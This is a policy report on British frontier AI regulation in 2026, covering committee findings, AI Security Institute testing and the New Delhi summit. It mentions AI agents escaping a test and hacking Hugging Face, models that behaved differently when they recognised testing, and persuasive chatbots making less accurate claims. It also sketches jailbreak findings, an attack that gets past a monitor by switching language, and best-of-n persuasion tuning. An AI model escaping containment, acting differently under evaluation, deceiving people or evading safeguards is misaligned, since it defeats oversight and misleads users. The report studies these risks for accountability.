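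The case for a frontier AI bill grew stronger in July, when several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. In a letter to Narayan on 4 September, published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. She also objected that Clifford had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while staying on as chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Clifford had advised the government to protect AISI's relationship with developers well before he took the job, so the appointment does not discredit that advice, but it meant that the Action Plan's author was now working for one of the companies a frontier AI bill would regulate.

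The Joint Committee on Human Rights criticised the existing system on other grounds. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026, it called the law "patchy and confused" and found that no single body co-ordinated the regulators. It also found that powerful developers could pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems, even though deployers are often worse placed to spot a risk. This is a problem for regulation at the point of use even when the AI does something ordinary, such as flagging workers for disciplinary action.

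Narayan (2026) told Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee, in a letter of 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions" under consideration. By early October he was saying he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He told an audience at the Labour conference that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it and copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there.

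In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) put Narayan's claim to lawyers. John Buyers of CMS said it overstated the law. A developer can train on licensed material or its own, and one that copies without permission usually risks a civil lawsuit rather than prosecution. British copyright law also does little about training abroad. Getty Images dropped its training claim against the image company Stability AI because it accepted that there was no evidence the training had happened in Britain.

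Even if Narayan had been right about the law, the government had wanted to lower both of his barriers. AI Growth Zones exist to supply the missing electricity and data centres, and ministers had favoured looser copyright rules in their own consultation. Neither barrier would keep a dangerous American model out of Britain.

In October the government also proposed new protections through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee said in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) that it would assess these protections against evidence on companies' safety testing and incident reporting. The committee had just heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, and then from representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind.

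On 18 November it published its conclusions in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The committee found that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety and identified ten gaps:

- no definition of acceptable harms and risk thresholds
- no statutory power to get access to models
- no independent verification of companies' safety claims
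- too few controls on training, containment and internal use before release
- no requirement for evidence of safety before release
- no mandatory reporting of incidents
- no power to restrict or halt deployment
- too few safeguards for releases that cannot be reversed
- inadequate liability and redress
- too little protection for whistleblowers

The seventh is the power that Narayan could not name in January. The eighth matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because a developer cannot take back the copies. Labour's original short bill would have filled the second gap and left most of the others open. The committee agreed with Leong that no single measure would be enough. It suggested five approaches, including an international convention and a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, and asked the government for a strategy that combined them.

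The MPs also made an economic case for regulation. By their reading of OECD estimates, AI could make Britain's economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, but only if people trusted it enough to use it. They did not show how much of that growth depended on trust in frontier developers. A firm choosing accounting software, for example, may care more about price and reliability. Still, they presented regulation as a way to help Britain win the race on AI adoption, as Kendall had wanted, whereas ministers had tended to treat it as a burden.

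### Would a British law cost access to models?

On 30 November Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). At a Commons committee that day, he told Byrne he wanted to start "a new conversation about AI", according to a transcript Byrne posted (*Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). Khan's *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* (2026) notes that he set out four principles, including independent verification, but did not commit to new laws.

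Six days later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, came close to ruling them out. He told the BBC that it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He said independent testing before release should not become a legal duty, because Britain might then lose access to frontier models. He thought no country could pass such a law alone, and that having rules but nobody to regulate was as bad as having all the companies and no rules. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could* (Constantin, 2026) also reported that officials feared AISI could lose its early access to American tools if there were a new regulator. Days before, the head of MI6 had called for testing before release to become the norm.

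Reynolds had a point about leverage. California can impose duties on frontier developers partly because many of them are based there, and a company would lose less by leaving Britain than by leaving the United States or the European Union. But the risk of companies leaving depends on what the law requires. Leading developers seem unlikely to abandon British customers to avoid a legal duty to do what most of them already do voluntarily. A power to block releases would be more likely to drive them away. Reynolds's objection is therefore much stronger against the committee's full list than against the short bill Labour first planned.

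The officials' fear is a version of Clifford's worry about trust, and it is harder to dismiss. Parliament could reduce the risk they describe by writing early access into law and giving enforcement to a different body.

Byrne replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. This works for a company with British customers and revenue to protect, but much less well for an open-weight Chinese model that people download for free. His committee had warned that such models are difficult to control after release.

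Reynolds's argument is also hard to reconcile with what the government told peers in January. Baroness Kidron had warned on 8 January that dependence on a few foreign companies could leave Britain unable to act as a sovereign state. Leong answered that agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere would ensure "resilient access" to their models. That access would not be resilient if Britain could lose it by making a safety test compulsory.

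## The AI Security Institute and the New Delhi summit

Britain had no frontier AI bill, so its main check on the most powerful models was AISI's voluntary testing. The 2025 Spending Review had given the institute £240 million, and the government called its testing team the biggest of any state-backed AI body (UK government, 2025). It had more than 100 technical staff, including some who had held senior roles at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By the end of 2025 they had tested over 30 advanced models, according to AISI's *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025).

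### How AISI tests a model

A developer gives AISI access to a version of its model, sometimes before release and sometimes with different safeguards from the public version. Researchers test the model by asking it hundreds of science questions, having it write laboratory instructions, letting it operate on a simulated computer network and trying to get it to break its safety rules. They usually run each task ten times, because a model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

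The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gave the first public account of the results. In one experiment, people with no scientific background wrote protocols, or step-by-step laboratory instructions, for recovering a virus. Some used a frontier model and others had only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high with the model, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. Because this ratio compares odds rather than probabilities, if one in ten people in the internet group had succeeded, about one in three would have succeeded with the model.

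A feasible protocol is still far from a weapon, because someone has to get the materials and do the work. AISI checked selected model-written protocols in a laboratory. It also said its internal studies showed that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, but it gave no figures.

The second result concerns safeguards. AISI's experts posed as attackers and tested two models, released six months apart, for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets a model to answer many kinds of forbidden request. For requests about biological misuse, the earlier model took ten minutes to break with a publicly known trick, while the later one took more than seven hours and a new technique, about 40 times the effort.

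Developers can evidently make misuse much harder when they try. But AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, and basic jailbreaks still worked on some recent models. More capable models weren't reliably better protected. The report did not name the companies or models, so an MP reading it could not tell whose safeguards had taken ten minutes to break.

Test results like these go out of date quickly. On one simulated network, models were getting better at the easiest of the first three stages of an attack but rarely managed the next two. The report covered models released up to October 2025, and nine months later OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face.

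A model might also hide its abilities by deliberately doing badly on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI searched more than 2,700 records of past tests and found no model reasoning about doing this, although a few models recognised that they were being tested and behaved differently. The search relied on reasoning that models had written out, so it could have missed a model that sandbagged without writing about it.

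### Chatbots that change minds

AISI also studies how models affect the people who use them. Its largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Science* in December 2025. Its three experiments covered 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. The models argued for set positions in conversation, and participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. The researchers compared them with people who had not had a persuasive conversation.

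Tailoring a chatbot's arguments to each voter, which many people worry about, added less than one point to the shift in opinion. Telling models to use plenty of evidence had a larger effect. Those models shifted opinion by 10.6 points on average, against 8.3 for models simply told to be persuasive. A model's size mattered less than the later training that shapes how it behaves. Training a model with ten times as much computing power would add an estimated 1.6 points, whereas two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5.

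Hackenburg and colleagues also made a small model more persuasive. They trained a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds, then had it choose the best of at least 12 replies at each turn. This raised the small model's effect from about six points to nine, roughly level with a version of GPT-4o from 2024. Anyone can download the small model, and Labour's bill, aimed at frontier developers, would not have covered a campaign group that used the same method.

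The more persuasive models were also less accurate. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to use facts, fact-checking rated 62% of its claims as accurate, compared with 78% otherwise. False claims did not seem to make the models more persuasive, because telling another model to make things up did not make it more convincing. The UK AI Security Institute's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model making dozens of claims may run out of good ones.

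The real-world effect is probably smaller. The researchers paid participants, whose conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and most voters are unlikely to choose to debate subjects such as tax with a chatbot. However, more than a third of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. In a separate AISI experiment, people who researched political issues with a chatbot ended up about as well informed as people who searched the web.

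### Work with other governments

AISI provided the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the 2026 edition, which came out in February, shortly before the New Delhi summit. The report gives governments a shared account of the evidence but does not recommend policy.

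AISI also chairs a network of similar government bodies that it helped to launch. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that ten other countries, including France and Japan, had such bodies by November 2026, and that Britain had often helped to set them up. Members can compare methods and check one another's results. The network began as a group of AI safety institutes. In 2025 it changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" as AISI had.

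### The Alignment Project and its funders

On 20 February, as the summit closed, ministers announced the first grants from AISI's Alignment Project, which pays outside researchers to work on making AI systems reliably act as their developers and users intend. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* put the fund at over £27 million for about 60 projects in eight countries, or about £450,000 each on average. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. The other backers included Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, charitable funders and public bodies in Canada and Australia.

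Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and researchers could also get computing time and advice from AISI's scientists. University teams often can't afford to run experiments on large models, so the computing time may matter as much as the money to some of them.

The government promised a second round of the Alignment Project fund that summer. By August, the fund's website said the UK AI Security Institute probably would not run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

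OpenAI and Anthropic were now paying into a fund run by the institute that tests their models. The government's announcement did not mention any conflict of interest or explain how AISI would manage one. Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, came closest to addressing this when she said that no organisation could solve the hardest problems alone and that the field needed independent teams testing different approaches.

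That is a good reason for companies to fund outside research, but it doesn't settle whether the money should go through the institute that tests their models. The direct risk looks small, because the money goes to researchers elsewhere and AISI could afford to lose OpenAI's contribution, which equals about 2% of its Spending Review settlement. Company money could still influence which problems researchers choose to study. Publishing the rules on funders' role in choosing projects would help to address that concern.

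AISI depends on the companies far more for access to their models than for grant funding. Because it needs a developer's permission to test future models, it has a reason to be tactful about the current ones, whoever pays for the grants. There is no evidence that AISI has softened a finding for this reason, but outsiders could not check because its trends report did not name companies.

### What ministers took to New Delhi

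The AI Impact Summit ran from 16 to 20 February. It was the fourth in a series that Britain started at Bletchley Park in 2023 to discuss the dangers of advanced AI. David Lammy, then deputy prime minister, led the British delegation with Narayan.

The ministers' message was mostly about growth. In the UK government's *UK to champion how AI can supercharge growth* (2026), they said AI would help doctors diagnose faster, teachers tailor lessons and councils deliver services in minutes, and they claimed over £100 billion of private investment since taking office. Lammy mentioned "robust and fair safety standards" but proposed none. Narayan linked even the Alignment Project to growth, presenting alignment research as a way to win the public trust that adoption needs.

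The delegation also brought three projects from the AI for Development programme, which aims to help poorer countries benefit from AI:

- a hub to make AI work in 40 African languages, which could benefit up to 700 million people
- a computing hub at the University of Cape Town, in partnership with Canada
- an observatory to support responsible AI in South and South-East Asia

The £58 million in the press release was, according to its notes, Britain's total contribution to a programme launched in 2023. The notes gave no separate budget for the three projects, but these were still the most concrete things Britain took to the summit. A farmer or nurse who speaks only Hausa gets little from a chatbot that works well only in English.

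### A declaration that Britain could sign

Britain endorsed the New Delhi declaration, as did the United States and China. The list published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 90 countries, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund. Fortune (2026) counted 88 countries and organisations when the text came out, so some presumably joined later.

Signing the declaration committed governments to almost nothing. In most of its sections, which cover subjects such as skills, science, energy and access to computing, governments "take note of" or "recognize" a voluntary scheme. One of these schemes is a charter on spreading access to AI, and another is a collection of successful uses for other countries to copy. The firmest promise, at the end, is that signatories "remain committed to advancing our shared aspirations".

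The word "safety" does not appear in the text. The section on security says that understanding "potential security aspects remains important" and favours voluntary measures led by industry. It also mentions a Trusted AI Commons, a shared library of tests and tools, which the summit had earlier considered under the name "AI Safety Commons", as the consultancy DGA Group (2026) noted.

A year earlier, Britain had refused to sign the declaration at the Paris summit. Twycross (2025), a government minister, wrote to a Conservative peer that Britain agreed with much of the text and had signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity. In the same letter, Twycross repeated the government's objections over global governance and national security. The fact-checking charity Full Fact said at the time that refusing would damage Britain's credibility (*UK's failure to sign AI Action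 statement undermines credibility*, 2025).

By those standards, Britain should also have refused to sign the New Delhi declaration. It does not mention national security or include anything practical about how countries would govern AI together. The obvious difference from Paris is that the United States signed this one. Britain made the same choice as the United States both times, which makes its stated reasons for refusing in Paris less convincing.

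The UK may have signed for other reasons, which have little to do with the quality of the text. The text required nothing of its signatories, so it was easy to sign. Staying out would have offended India, where British firms earn more than £47.5 billion a year by the government's figures. Ministers may also have decided that refusing to sign in Paris had gained them little.

### Did the summit push safety aside?

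Cyrus Hodes, co-founder of AI Safety Connect, which held its own events in Delhi during the week of the summit, complained that the word safety "keeps missing from the title" of these meetings and said he feared it was missing from the agenda too (Asianet Newsable). At one of those events, Bengio warned that AI would be able to do most human cognitive tasks within years rather than decades.

Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much* predicted before the summit that such a broad agenda would produce few concrete results. It contrasted New Delhi with Bletchley, where governments including the United States and China had acknowledged the risk of losing control of AI.

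Amnesty International objected for a different reason. It was worried about AI that governments already use in policing, surveillance and welfare, and said voluntary pledges could not replace enforceable rules, according to JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026). So a summit that focused on superintelligence might have disappointed Amnesty as well.

Others welcomed the wider agenda. techUK, which sent a delegation, praised the summit for giving poorer countries a voice that earlier summits had not. Nidhi Singh, in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection of essays from the research centre Carnegie India, wrote that the New Delhi summit had prioritised questions that the safety-oriented summits had not. This is a strong argument, because most of the world's people live in countries that will not build frontier models, and many of them need electricity, computing and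 models that work in their own languages before they can benefit from AI.

The two agendas also overlap more than the argument about the summit's title suggests. techUK (2026) reported that leading AI companies made voluntary commitments in New Delhi to share anonymised findings on how people use AI and to improve testing in under-represented languages. Better language testing is useful for safety because, as AISI's trends report points out, an attacker may get past a model's safeguards by using a language that the system monitoring it does not understand.

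The New Delhi summit dropped work that earlier summits had started. Time found that the companies' new commitments did not overtly mention previous summits' attempts at coordination. The American official Michael Kratsios told delegates that his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI. Britain had founded the summit series to deal with frontier risks and was well placed to press the subject. Its main contribution was a research fund, which was worth having but placed no requirements on developers.

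### Anthropic releases a model without British testing

In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Anthropic was one of the Alignment Project's funders, but its support for AISI's research had not guaranteed that AISI could examine its models.

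Later that month, according to reports, AISI would not get to test new models from OpenAI or Anthropic. This was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The White House wanted American officials to review the models first, "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

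On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request and that American developers could again share models with AISI before release (The Straits Times, 2026, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*). The next day Narayan said the institute would keep its early access (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

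The episode weakens Reynolds's December warning that Britain might lose access to frontier models if it passed a testing law, because AISI had already missed models without such a law. A British law would have given the companies a reason to argue with Washington in September, but it might not have preserved AISI's access, since they would have had to choose between a legal duty in London and a request from the White House.

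Cavanaugh and Camilleri considered AISI highly effective but thought its approach, built around early access to models, was under threat. They wanted it to prove its worth beyond its relationships with frontier developers. Some of its work already needs no developer's permission. In later tests, AISI found that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. It can download open-weight models itself, but only after they have been released to the public.

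### The Manchester Compact

Burnham responded by seeking a new international agreement. On 30 November the Prime Minister's Office said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The first three are much closer to Bletchley's concerns than to the message Lammy and Narayan took to New Delhi.

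The G20 is a sensible place to seek a compact because its members include the United States, China and India, but it is also where American opposition would do the most damage. Brookings (2026), a Washington think tank, interpreted America's signature in New Delhi as a sign that the United States might support voluntary cooperation while opposing formal global governance. Burnham could therefore probably get American support for a compact that requires as little of its signatories as the New Delhi declaration did.

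Independent checks will be the hardest part of the compact to agree on. In September the White House objected to a close ally testing American models before US officials had reviewed them, and China may be no more willing to let foreign testers examine its models. If the compact lets each government decide who may check its companies' models, AISI will be no more certain of seeing the next model before its release.
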